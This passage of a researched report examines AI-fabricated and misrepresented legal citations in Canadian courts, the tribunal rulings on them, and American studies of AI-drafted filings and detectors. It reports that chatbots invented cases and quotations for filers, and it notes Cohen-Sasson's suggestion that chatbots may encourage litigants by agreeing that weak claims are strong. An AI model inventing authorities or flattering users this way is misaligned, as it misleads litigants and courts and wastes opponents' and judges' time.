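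Courts could reduce the imbalance by using AI to read filings. Braswell already uses it to vet court documents. The British Columbia Court of Appeal has been more cautious. It told Canadian Lawyer that its law clerks may consult AI-generated summaries on CanLII, a website that publishes Canadian court decisions, but generally may not use generative AI to support judicial work. The court's technology committee is evaluating AI for summarising. A good summary of a 60-page argument could save a judge an hour or more if she could trust it to include the important cases.

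## Invented court decisions and the work of checking them

All 40 cases in the worked example were real, so the judge only had to decide which ones mattered. With an AI-generated filing, she often has more to check, because the tool may have invented a case, made up a quotation from a real one, or cited a real one for a point it does not support. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris who keeps the best-known database of such incidents, labels these errors "Fabricated", "False Quotes" and "Misrepresented". Many filings in his database contain more than one of them.

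Invented cases may not remain the main problem, though they get most of the headlines. In February 2026 a United States federal appeal court observed that AI errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law, according to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026).

### Finding out whether a case exists

Canadian courts give each decision a neutral citation, a code giving the year, the court and a number. For example, 2024 BCSC 285 is decision 285 of 2024 from the Supreme Court of British Columbia. A lawyer who types a citation into CanLII will find the right case, a different case or nothing.

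A citation that leads to a different case does not prove that an AI tool invented it, because people also copy numbers wrongly. Mach (2026) reports in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* that Courtready, a Canadian company that makes legal research tools, compared case names with neutral citations in nearly 2,500 Federal Court decisions. It found 38 in which the court itself had paired a name with the wrong citation. Anyone checking a citation therefore has to search by case name as well.

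Failing to find a case does not prove it was invented, since some older decisions are not online. Establishing that a case does not exist can take much longer than finding one that does, and eventually the checker has to ask whoever filed the document for a copy. In *Hussein v. Canada*, a 2025 immigration case, the Federal Court could not locate several authorities and issued several directions requiring the applicant to supply them. Visto.ai, a research tool designed for immigration lawyers, had invented two cases. The applicant's lawyer revealed using it only after those directions, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*.

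Invented cases used to be easier to recognise. Tom Macintosh Zheng, Courtready's co-founder, said that earlier AI tools produced generic names such as Smith v. Doe or left out the neutral citation, while current ones produce much more realistic references (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026)). Justice David Masuhara of the Supreme Court of British Columbia said in National Magazine's *Where's the source for this* that he now treats a very polished document from a self-represented litigant as a possible "yellow flag". In one of his cases, a lawyer looked up 20 decisions that the other side had cited and could find only one, which was the decision being challenged in court.

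Published rulings can also make an invented case look real. A judge who criticises a party for citing an invented case usually has to name it, so a search for that name may bring up the judge's genuine ruling. The legal database Lexis has started adding a notice to such rulings that they contain "unverifiable citations", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

Software can do much of this first check. Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers developers a service that compares every citation in a document with more than 18 million in its collection, as Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. For Canadian cases, Courtready provides a tool called CaseCheck, which extracts the citations from a list and lets the user look up each one with a click, though the user must still decide whether the case exists.

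### Finding out what a real case says

To check a quotation, a lawyer opens the judgment and searches for a distinctive phrase, which normally takes a few minutes. The search may fail even if the quotation is genuine, because the litigant may have translated it from French or the judgment may be an old scan that the computer cannot search properly. *Continued misuse of generative AI in Canadian courts* (Cook, 2026) describes an Ontario case in which a lawyer attributed a quotation to a real Court of Appeal decision, but neither the opposing lawyer nor the judge could find it there.

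A real case cited for the wrong point usually takes the longest to check. Its name and citation code are correct, and it may even concern the same area of law. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that such a citation can pass both a database check and a quick skim. The only method Hicks lists for catching it is a careful read.

Suppose a litigant cites a 90-paragraph judgment for the rule that a court must grant an adjournment to anyone without a lawyer. The opposing lawyer first looks for the passage the litigant might have had in mind. If paragraph 40 seems to state the rule, she has to check whether the judge was adopting it or only summarising the losing side's argument. She then reads the facts and the result, because a judge who granted one adjournment to a person in hospital did not necessarily create a rule for everyone. If no paragraph supports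 the litigant, she has to read enough of the judgment to be confident of that.

She also has to explain all this to the court. A judge can quickly confirm that a search returned nothing, but if the case is real, the litigant can dispute her reading of it, and the judge may have to read it too. In one Federal Court dispute, a party cited a real decision called *Fontaine* for a rule about when a court may order a witness to attend. *Fontaine* was about motions in an appeal, which someone could discover only by knowing or reading the case.

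AI models can also help with this reading. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, and a current model can compare a judgment with a litigant's description of it in seconds. That could show a lawyer where to look first, but she would still have to read the passage before telling a judge that the other side had misstated the law.

### Zhang v. Chen and the duty to check

The first known Canadian ruling on AI-invented cases was British Columbia's *Zhang v. Chen* (2024 BCSC 285). A lawyer, Chong Ke, had applied for parenting time on behalf of a father. Her application relied on only two cases, according to Fasken's *Cautionary tales of using AI chatbots* (2024), and ChatGPT had invented both. The opposing lawyers could not find them and asked for copies. Ke withdrew the cases, and the application went ahead without them.

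The other side asked Masuhara to make Ke personally pay special costs, a higher award than usual. They wanted this partly to penalize Ke and partly to compensate them for the time they had spent looking for the cases, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Landmark decision about hallucinated legal authorities*.

Masuhara wrote that citing fake cases is "an abuse of process" and "tantamount to making a false statement to the court", Global News (2024) reported. He still refused special costs, which require a serious abuse of the judicial system or deliberate dishonest or malicious misconduct, and he found that Ke had not intended to deceive. Mach (2026) notes in *Body of court rulings on AI-hallucinated materials offer few new insights* that she had also apologised and tried to correct the error.

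Ke instead had to pay ordinary costs for four half-days, according to the Prince George Citizen's *BC judge calls lawyer's use of fake AI cases alarming*. Masuhara also ordered her to review all her files (CTV News' *B.C. lawyer who submitted ChatGPT hallucinations to the court*). Ordinary costs usually cover only part of a legal bill, so the mother probably still paid for part of the search.

In *Hussein*, by contrast, the Federal Court did award special costs, after the lawyer had not been fully open about using AI, according to Mondaq. The two judges applied their own courts' rules, but candour seems to have mattered in both cases. Admitting the error early also saves the other side from continuing to search for invented decisions.

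Self-represented litigants are not bound by lawyers' professional duty not to mislead a court. But the principle in *Wu v. Murray* (2025 BCCA 365), that responsibility stays with the person using the AI tool, is broad enough to apply to both groups.

LIANS, which insures Nova Scotia's lawyers, similarly advises in *Self-represented litigants using AI* that anyone who files fake material abuses the court's process, though a layperson is not subject to the same rules as a lawyer. An appeal court quoted in the American College of Trial Lawyers' *Canadian Cases Involving Improper Use of AI in Court Proceedings* (2026) warned that lawyers and self-represented litigants alike "should not expect leniency" if they ignore clear requirements.

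A self-represented litigant can look up a citation on CanLII almost as easily as a lawyer can, but deciding whether a judgment supports a legal proposition is much harder without training. The BC Provincial Court's *Guidance on using AI to prepare for court* (2026) tells litigants and lawyers to check everything they file and to be extra careful with AI-assisted material. Even so, not everyone who takes care will be able to notice a misstated case.

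### Three rulings from the summer of 2026

In a Quebec divorce case over dividing the couple's assets, a man representing himself wrote an argument that cited four cases ChatGPT had invented, including two that he attributed to the Supreme Court of Canada. A lawyer he consulted told him that the cases did not exist, but he filed the argument without removing them. On 11 August the Quebec Court of Appeal ordered him to pay his ex-wife $1,000, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec man ordered to pay $1,000* (2026).

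A day later, the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal imposed a much heavier consequence in *Arbuckle v. Tanner*, though the false material was evidence, not case law. A self-represented father was appealing an order about parenting time and child support. He had to file a transcript of the trial and confirm that he had ordered it from a certified court reporter. He named a transcription company but had used AI tools to prepare the transcript himself, as Mach (2026) recounts in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI*.

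Lynn Connors, a lawyer for his former partner, noticed that the transcript was incomplete and asked the court to dismiss the appeal. The court gave him another chance. Connors compared his second version with a transcript she had ordered independently and found 39 discrepancies. She contacted the transcriber named on his versions, who said she had not prepared or certified either of them. Connors and a colleague had to bring a second motion to dismiss.

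The father eventually admitted using AI but blamed it for creating the false certification without his knowledge. Justice Robin Gogan wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool". She found that he had minimised his responsibility, had apologised only after the other side caught him, and had a long record of unsuccessful litigation. She called his conduct "non-compliance well disguised as compliance" and dismissed the appeal, even though he said he could now get a proper transcript.

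A citation search would not have exposed that transcript. Macintosh Zheng has proposed that courts give AI-generated evidence no weight until the party offering it can show where it came from and why it can be trusted. He concedes that the rule would not help when someone conceals the use of AI and the opponent doesn't object. In *Arbuckle*, the objection depended on Connors having a second transcript for comparison.

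The largest payment, $31,150, was ordered by a disciplinary tribunal in Ontario. The Law Society Tribunal had suspended the lawyer Shahryar Mazaheri's licence in November 2024 over allegations of mortgage fraud. He represented himself in two motions, asking the tribunal to lift the suspension and exclude the regulator's evidence. He used generative AI, in particular the chatbot Grok, to produce his written arguments and affidavits, which cited tribunal decisions that did not exist and real cases that did not support him. The panel called the result "gibberish", according to *Ontario lawyer ordered to pay $31,150 after submitting AI-fabricated case law* (Wilson, 2026).

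Mazaheri apologised and said he had relied too heavily on AI because he could not retain a lawyer. The panel called this "a non-explanation", because he was responsible for his filings no matter who helped him. In June it ordered him to pay the Law Society of Ontario $31,150. Macintosh Zheng told Law Times that the previous Canadian record for AI misuse was $17,550, in an Alberta appeal.

Mazaheri's $31,150 covered the regulator's full costs of two failed motions and was not simply a fine for inventing cases. The panel treated the irresponsible use of AI as an aggravating factor in deciding that he should bear all the costs, but it made no finding of professional misconduct. Comparing the amount with the Quebec litigant's $1,000 is therefore a poor way to judge how seriously each tribunal took the false citations.

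### How many cases there are

Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). The United States dominates the database, partly because its court records are easier to search. Kaste (2026) reported in *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* that US cases made up about 800 of the roughly 1,200 listed in April.

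Hicks says that more than 800 of the cases involve lawyers and that most involve people representing themselves. Her rounded figures suggest that self-represented litigants account for about three in five. Mach reported in May that Charlotin had listed at least 150 Canadian decisions since *Zhang*.

Courtready's tracker covers only Canada. In June, Macintosh Zheng counted 7 decisions from 2024, 87 from 2025 and 74 from 2026 so far, for a total of 168. Self-represented parties were involved in 81 percent of them. That share may be higher than Charlotin's worldwide figure partly because the Canadian count includes small tribunals where people usually appear without a lawyer.

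By 13 April, Courtready had found 249 invented citations in 138 decisions from 45 courts and tribunals, according to National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026). In 74 percent of the decisions, the judge or adjudicator had found or presumed that AI was responsible. The citations in the other decisions were also fictitious, but their origin was less clear.

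Charlotin's and Courtready's Canadian totals are close, but they are not independent. Charlotin credits Courtready as the source for all six Canadian decisions listed between 20 and 28 May 2026. All six involved self-represented litigants, and three came from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and condominium disputes. The known consequences were milder than Mazaheri's. One litigant received a warning, another had to pay $100, and the Federal Court removed from its record a third litigant's written argument, which contained six invented cases. Charlotin lists no sanction in the other three.

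*AI on trial* (Green, 2026) describes Canadian Lawyer's analysis of a much larger set of Canadian decisions, 388 in all, that mention AI in any way, not only in connection with invented cases. The decisions come from 77 courts and tribunals and date from 2021 to mid-2025. They include disputes over police facial recognition and the case of a man seeking disability benefits who said that AI had replaced his old job.

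Worldwide, the number of invented-citation cases appears to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Adam Goldenberg, a litigator at McCarthy Tétrault, told Mach that such cases are an "infinitesimally small minority" of court cases.

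Some of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. His quarterly figures total about 1,840 cases before July, but his database listed only 1,522 at the end of May. June alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 300, so he probably found many of the earlier cases months later. Courtready's count for 2025 similarly rose from 80 in April to 87 in June. The fourth-quarter figure of 117 still looks low, but late additions could make the decline from the first quarter to the third smaller or larger.

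The Canadian figures so far do not show a fall. Courtready had counted 74 decisions by mid-June, compared with 87 in all of 2025. Macintosh Zheng expected the problem to get worse, partly because better tools make invented citations more convincing. He and Charlotin may both be right about the tools, since a model that makes fewer mistakes can also make the remaining ones harder to notice.

### What the lists leave out

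Both trackers depend on published rulings, so an invented case appears in them only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it. Many go unrecorded. A lawyer may spot a fake case and persuade the other side to withdraw it, or the parties may settle. A judge may reject an argument for another reason and never look up its citations. Even *Zhang* might have gone unrecorded if the other side had accepted the withdrawal of the two cases and not asked for costs.

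The lists probably miss misstated cases more often than invented ones, because a misstated case is harder to detect and looks more like an ordinary legal mistake. Lawyers overstated what precedents supported long before ChatGPT, and a judge who thinks a party has misread a case may say so without considering whether AI was involved. The totals can also change with judges' attention. Judges may check more citations after reading about *Zhang*, or stop writing about such incidents after dealing with many of them.

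False citations can also end up in decisions, where they can hurt a party who never used a chatbot. In November 2026, Mach reported in *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* that an adjudicator had relied on a non-existent authority in deciding to take away the refugee status of a man who had lived in Canada since 2016. A Federal Court judge held that the error undermined the decision. In March, La Presse had reported that a Quebec Superior Court ruling also appeared to cite fictitious cases, though nobody had established that AI was responsible.

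### Why real citations do not solve Griffin's problem

Griffin's warning in *Gerber* applies to irrelevant filings even when all their citations are accurate. In the worked example, CaseCheck could confirm all 40 citations, but the judge would still have to work out that 37 of them were irrelevant.

Mazaheri's filings contained both problems. In notes on his citations, included in an appendix to the ruling, the Law Society questions whether some of the cited decisions exist and what some real rules or paragraphs have to do with the point he was making. Anyone can check a database to see whether a decision exists, but judging its relevance requires someone who understands the dispute.

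Hicks makes a similar distinction when she discusses recent tests of AI-written legal arguments. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that a higher court had set aside. A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a case, can catch the last mistake. For weak arguments, she recommends a lawyer who knows the client and the case, but self-represented litigants don't have one.

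If Charlotin is right that better technology is reducing invented citations, judges will spend less time searching for cases that do not exist. They may also lose an easy reason to reject some bad filings. The Federal Court could remove an argument containing six invented cases without deciding whether the rest of it made sense. A litigant who checks 40 citations and finds them all real may feel more confident about filing the whole list.

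## How many filings are written with AI, and how those cases end

Nobody appears to have measured how many Canadian litigants write their filings with AI, or how their cases turn out. The lists that Charlotin and Courtready keep cannot show either, because they include a filing only after someone catches a false citation. Three studies from 2026 examine large numbers of American cases, two in the federal trial courts and one in state courts. All three found signs that AI use is growing fast, but their evidence on how it affects a case is much less clear.

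### More Americans are suing without a lawyer

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases going back to 2005. They left out prisoners' cases and mass lawsuits over matters such as defective products. For almost two decades, about 11 percent of the remaining cases had a self-represented party. The share reached 16.8 percent in the fiscal year ending September 2025.

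The number of these cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year before fiscal 2023 to 41,490 in 2025, and they accounted for 59 percent of the growth in civil filings. The two official sources that Shah and Levy used disagree about the level but not about the direction:

| Fiscal year | Self-represented share, court administrators' figures | Self-represented share, Federal Judicial Center records |
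|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million federal filings from 2008 to 2025. The share with a self-represented plaintiff rose from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 percent afterwards. The later figure is close to Shah and Levy's 16.8 percent but not directly comparable, because Cohen-Sasson counted only plaintiffs and averaged almost three years, while Shah and Levy included defendants and covered a single year. Both studies also use the Federal Judicial Center's records, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had used separate data.

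Cohen-Sasson found that the share grew by less than a tenth of a percentage point per year before ChatGPT's release and by three points per year afterward, with no clear jump at the release date. People take time to discover a new tool, so a gradual rise is roughly what one would expect if AI were responsible.

Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, who brought an average of 19,705 cases a year between 2015 and 2022, and 39,167 in 2025. Over the same period, cases in which only the defendant had no lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

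The self-represented share rose sharply in "simple" types of cases and barely moved in "complex" ones. Shah and Levy sorted 86 types into these two groups by how often people had gone without a lawyer before ChatGPT. Civil rights claims (51 percent), foreclosures (31 percent) and employment discrimination (18 percent) counted as simple, while patents (3 percent) and insurance disputes (5 percent) counted as complex.

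They reason that people hire a lawyer when the help is worth more to them than the fee. A chatbot makes that help worth a little less, so people who were nearly undecided go without a lawyer. More people should be nearly undecided in the kinds of case where many already managed alone. Simple cases also depend more on the first document, and the federal courts publish fill-in forms for many of them. A patent case may need expert witnesses and years of work, which a chatbot can't supply.

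This comparison has a weakness, because the simple group would have gained more percentage points even if self-representation had grown by half in every type of case. A type that started at 30 percent would have gained 15 points, and one that started at 4 percent only 2. Cohen-Sasson's breakdown suggests that the difference was not only arithmetical. In a mixed category called "other statutory" cases, the share rose from 11.23 to 19.51 percent, a bigger gain than in civil rights, where it rose from 28.16 to 35.60 percent. The share hardly changed in intellectual property cases and fell in social security and immigration cases.

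The increase was also spread across the country. In all but six states, the number of self-represented cases in 2025 was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Vermont was the extreme case, going from about 45 a year to 1,121 in 2024. Most of the new cases came from immigrants asking a judge to make the government decide long-pending applications. They had shared instructions online, and one Reddit user described drafting the papers with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review them.

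The study's most direct evidence that AI helped people get into court comes from Vermont, where those people had real applications and a real complaint about delay. But excluding Vermont would lower the national share for 2024 by only about half a percentage point.

### Whether AI explains the increase

Shah and Levy write that they do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Everyone with an internet connection got access to the same chatbots at the same time, so there is no unaffected comparison group. Yet in their conclusion they call the increase "technology-driven", which is a stronger claim than their caveat supports.

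Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects to this step. It argues that self-representation began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as American households fell deeper into debt. People who cannot pay a credit card bill get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. The simple cases in Shah and Levy's study, such as consumer debt and foreclosure, also tend to involve poorer people than patent or securities cases, so economic hardship could produce the same split.

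The response adds a political explanation for 2025, when the largest increase occurred. More people may have had to sue for themselves because the federal government had cut back on suing on their behalf. The new administration had frozen new civil rights litigation by the Justice Department, and by October the consumer protection agency had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions.

Shah and Levy's data fit parts of this argument better than others. In the Federal Judicial Center records, the self-represented share did rise before ChatGPT, from 12.5 percent in 2021 to 14.1 percent in 2022. But it had also been 14.1 percent in 2019, so the rise only reversed a dip during the pandemic. The debt explanation fits less well because the growth was among plaintiffs. If more people were being sued over unpaid bills in federal court, the number of self-represented defendants should have gone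 up, but it went down. Hardship could still have led more people to sue a lender or an employer without a lawyer.

The political explanation cannot account for the earlier growth. According to the court administrators' figures, the share had already risen from 11.4 to 14.5 percent by September 2024, four months before the administration took office. That is more than half of the total rise since 2023. Politics may well have added to the increase in 2025.

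The response also says that the self-represented share grew from 10 to 14 percent between 2008 and 2012, which would make the recent rise look less unusual. But *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports court administrators' figures in which the share in the 89 main federal districts stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent every year from 2005 to 2022. The response may have used the Judicial Center records, in which the share is higher.

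That paper also tries to isolate AI's effect in a different way, by comparing self-representation among people outside prison with self-representation among prisoners, who mostly cannot use chatbots. Subtracting one trend from the other removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a change in how courts record cases. The comparison has limits, because nearly all prisoners already sue without a lawyer and their share has little room to rise. A consumer debt crisis or a retreat from civil rights enforcement would also affect people outside prison more.

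The same paper finds the largest increases in cases that require a lot of drafting. It also reports that self-representation in social security appeals fell from an average of 6.4 percent before 2023 to 4.0 percent in 2025. The law caps representatives' fees in those appeals, so help is easier to afford. This is some evidence that people turn to AI mainly when they can't find an affordable lawyer, though the cap existed long before chatbots and doesn't explain the timing of the drop.

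Rising case totals alone are weak evidence of AI use. American state courts received 12.5 million new civil cases in 2023, up from 11.3 million the year before, mostly because of contract disputes, according to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. A researcher at the National Center for State Courts told Law360 that court administrators do not know whether AI is responsible. AI is unlikely to be the main reason for an increase that early, since Shah and Levy found AI-written text in only 1 percent of the federal complaints they checked from 2023.

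A randomised experiment would give a much better answer. A legal clinic could offer an AI drafting tool to people chosen by lottery from its waiting list, then compare how many in each group went to court and how their cases ended. Some of the others would use ChatGPT anyway, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is, but the economy and politics would affect both groups alike. AI is the best single explanation for the timing and pattern of the increase, but without an experiment like this, nobody can say how many of the additional cases it caused.

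### More activity in each case

Each federal case has a docket, a running list of its motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to cases in the 54 of 94 federal districts that publish complete data. Before AI, cases with a self-represented party averaged 16.9 entries in their first 180 days. In the second quarter of 2025 they averaged 23.3, or 38 percent more. There were also more such cases, so the total number of these entries per court was up by 158 percent.

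Almost all the increase per case was in simple cases, where the average rose from 16.4 to 24.3 entries. In complex cases it went from 19.0 to 19.2. The average also rose in cases where both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5. Shah and Levy think lawyers are also using AI to draft more. If so, judges would face more filings even if every self-represented litigant stopped using chatbots.

A docket entry can be a one-line scheduling order or a 60-page motion, so these figures do not measure how long the documents are or how much time judges spend on them. They are more relevant to the repeated applications that worry the British Columbia Court of Appeal than to the length of filings, which Justice Griffin complained about.

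The busier cases did not take longer to finish. Shah and Levy looked at cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, and the share that closed within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range. They used this measure because looking only at closed cases can make courts seem to have become faster. For example, if half of all cases end after 6 months and the rest after 18, a researcher who checks a year after filing will find only the 6-month cases closed.

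Case outcomes changed only a little. Among self-represented cases that closed within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60 percent before AI and 63 percent after. The share that settled rose from roughly 20 to 23 percent, and the share that self-represented parties lost in a judgment fell from 19 to 13 percent. They won a judgment less than 1 percent of the time in both periods. Cases that last longer than six months may have changed in other ways.

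Georgetown Law argues that these results undermine Shah and Levy's description of self-represented litigants as a burden on courts. If litigants are losing less and settling more, they may be bringing better cases. Georgetown Law also accuses the paper of blaming people for using the only legal help they can afford, while giving too little attention to companies that file debt collection suits in bulk, some of them with AI.

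The response overstates the improvement because it leaves out the rise in dismissals. Dismissals and defeats together fell from about 79 to 76 percent. A court's workload depends on how many cases it gets and what happens in them, regardless of their merit. Early dismissals per quarter roughly doubled, from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, and settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900. Some of the additional litigants got something out of going to court, but judges also had to deal with many who did not.

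### Looking for AI in the text

To check whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 complaints (the documents that start American lawsuits) from each year from 2019 to 2026. They ran all 1,600 through Pangram, commercial software that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged only 1 of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, then 1.0 percent in 2023, 3.5 percent in 2024, 10.5 percent in 2025 and 18.0 percent in early 2026.

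Lawyers wrote many of these complaints, so 18 percent is not the share of self-represented litigants who use AI. The Georgetown response wrongly describes all the complaints as self-represented filings. The sample came from CourtListener, a public archive that depends largely on lawyers, journalists and researchers to upload documents, so it underrepresents complaints from people without lawyers. Because the sample has only 200 complaints, chance alone could put the true figure for 2026 anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent.

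Georgetown Law has several objections to the detector itself. Pangram's maker does not disclose how it works, and the independent test that Shah and Levy cited did not include legal writing. Other research has found that detectors wrongly flag text by people who write in English as a second language. In one study, paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's success rate from 70.3 to 4.6 percent.

Pangram mistakenly flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, all written before ChatGPT existed, as AI-written. False alarms therefore probably do not explain the rise, although the sample included few self-represented litigants, so it is a poor test of how the software treats people writing in a second language. The older complaints also can't be used to measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses. If it misses a lot, the true share is higher than 18 percent.

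Cohen-Sasson built a simpler detector and used it only on complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. The study covers 12,842 complaints from 2018 to 2025 in civil rights and "other statutory" cases. The detector measures three features that tend to distinguish AI text: sentences of more even length, more words typical of chatbots, and a wider vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson ranked the complaints on each feature and flagged those whose ranks averaged above the 75th percentile.

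Some people write like that without help, and the method also flagged complaints from before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson therefore subtracted the pre-ChatGPT rate from the later one. The difference was 13.9 percentage points for complaints that people wrote freely and 4.3 points for those on court forms, which leave less room for AI-written prose. With a looser or stricter cut-off, the first figure ranged from 15.4 to 10.3 points.

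As one check on the method, Cohen-Sasson notes that the flagged share rose almost in step with the number of people using ChatGPT. This is weak support, because any two things that grow steadily for three years will appear to move together. A more convincing check is that the share of freely written complaints with strong signs of all three features rose from about 2 percent before ChatGPT to about 8 percent afterwards, far more than one would expect if the features had become common separately.

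### How the flagged cases ended

The flagged complaints looked more like a lawyer's work. Among freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, the typical flagged one had 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.4 in the others. About 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70 percent of the rest, which makes it harder to attribute the flagged complaints to a few people who sue constantly.

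In court, however, the flagged complaints did worse:

| Freely written complaints in closed cases | AI-flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in wins is not meaningful because only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment. The difference in dismissals is too large to attribute easily to chance, but it involves few people. If judges had dismissed the 406 flagged cases in the comparison at the same rate as the unflagged cases, about 30 more would have survived.

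Those 30 people did not necessarily lose because they used AI. AI may have changed who sued. Someone with a hopeless claim might once have given up on writing a complaint but can now get one written in an evening, and the claim would fail however it was written. Testing whether the drafting itself hurt would require comparing the same claim written with and without AI. Cohen-Sasson also suggests that chatbots may add citations without the specific facts that federal judges look for in a complaint, and that they may encourage people by agreeing that a weak claim is strong. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

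The flag is also imperfect. Some flagged complaints are ordinary human writing, and some unflagged ones came from people who edited a chatbot's draft or used it only for research. These errors usually make two groups look more alike than they are, so the true gap between people who used AI and people who did not could be wider.

A bigger problem is that Cohen-Sasson compared only closed cases, and many recent cases were still open. The flagged complaints are more recent on average, because AI use kept growing through 2025. In any new group of cases, early dismissals come before settlements and trials, so the flagged group would have shown more dismissals even if AI had made no difference. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that the pending cases could distort the results. Shah and Levy's 180-day method would address much of this problem, and when they applied it to all self-represented cases, they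 found only a small rise in dismissals.

### Testing detectors on known AI filings

Most American civil cases are in state courts. The third study, *Detection Objection*, by Stanford researchers, examined complaints from four of these courts. In Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026, according to *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and adds that the figures leave out debt collection cases.

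Self-represented people used AI most. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints with signs of AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, while about a third of lawyers' complaints had such signs, according to the local news report *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (Focal News, 2026).

The researchers also showed that a study like this can easily go wrong. One detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Detectors look for habits of wording, and legal documents are difficult for them because the vocabulary is narrow and lawyers reuse standard passages. A phrase that looks mechanical in a personal essay may have been in every complaint of a given type for 40 years. Stanford HAI also points out that companies may not have trained commercial detectors on legal writing. Pangram was one of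 two detectors that either failed on these documents or needed extensive tuning.

To tune a detector, researchers need documents they know were written with AI. The Stanford group found them in Charlotin's database. If a judge has found that a filing cites nonexistent cases, AI almost certainly helped write it. The group combined nearly 1,000 of these filings with carefully chosen comparison documents to make a test collection called PhantomDocket.

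They then developed a method called ScoreMix, which uses a detector's scores to estimate how many filings in a group are more like the known AI filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the researchers run the detector on 100 known AI filings and 100 filings from before ChatGPT, and count the high scores in each set. They then run it on 300 new filings, count the high scores again, and work out what mixture of the two kinds would produce that many high scores.

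| Detector setting (invented) | High scores in 100 known AI filings | High scores in 100 older filings | High scores in 300 new filings | Estimated AI filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 0 | 40 (13%) | 100 of 300 |
| Middle | 80 | 5 | 90 (30%) | 100 of 300 |
| Loose | 100 | 60 | 220 (73%) | 100 of 300 |

At the middle setting, 300 filings without any AI would produce 15 high scores, and 300 AI filings would produce 240. The actual number, 90, is a third of the way from 15 to 240, so an estimated third of the filings are AI-written. The detector's raw result ranges from 13 to 73 percent depending on the setting, but the estimate stays the same because it corrects for each setting's error, measured on the known filings.

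The method works only if the known AI filings are typical of AI filings in general. They may not be, because people who get caught with invented cases are probably careless and may have pasted in a chatbot's answer unchanged. If a litigant rewrites the draft, the result may be closer to an older filing, and the method would miss it. This fits Stanford HAI's description of the estimates as conservative. The method could also overcount, since people who read a lot of chatbot prose may start to write like it.

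The 72 percent for Santa Clara's self-represented plaintiffs is far above the figures in the two federal studies, but the three studies are hard to compare. Shah and Levy's 18 percent covers both lawyers and self-represented people. Cohen-Sasson's 13.9 points are an average over a period that began when almost nobody had used ChatGPT. Each study also used a different detector, and people in Silicon Valley probably adopt new software earlier than most. The only safe conclusion is that the share is rising steeply.

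### Whether British Columbia is similar

The Court of Appeal's figures resemble the American ones in some ways. Self-representation has risen sharply since 2022, partly because it had dipped during the pandemic, and most of the people without lawyers started the appeal themselves. British Columbians can use the same chatbots as Americans, and many of them can't afford a lawyer either, so AI use among the province's self-represented litigants has very likely grown a lot.

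The results about how cases end are much harder to apply. The American studies follow new lawsuits, not appeals, and a federal judge can dismiss a lawsuit early if the facts in the complaint do not make a plausible claim. Also, the losing side in British Columbia usually has to pay part of the winner's legal bill, while in the United States each side normally pays its own. A hopeless case is therefore riskier in British Columbia, which may discourage some people who know the rule.

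The Court of Appeal doesn't need an AI detector to find out whether the problem has grown. Griffin's complaint was about length and relevance. To see whether self-represented litigants file more, the court could count the pages in each written argument, the cases it cites and the applications in each appeal, then compare 2019 with 2025. To assess relevance, a few lawyers could read a sample of arguments from both years, with the dates removed, and mark which points bore on an issue in the appeal. These comparisons would not prove that AI caused any increase.

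### When a judge suspects AI

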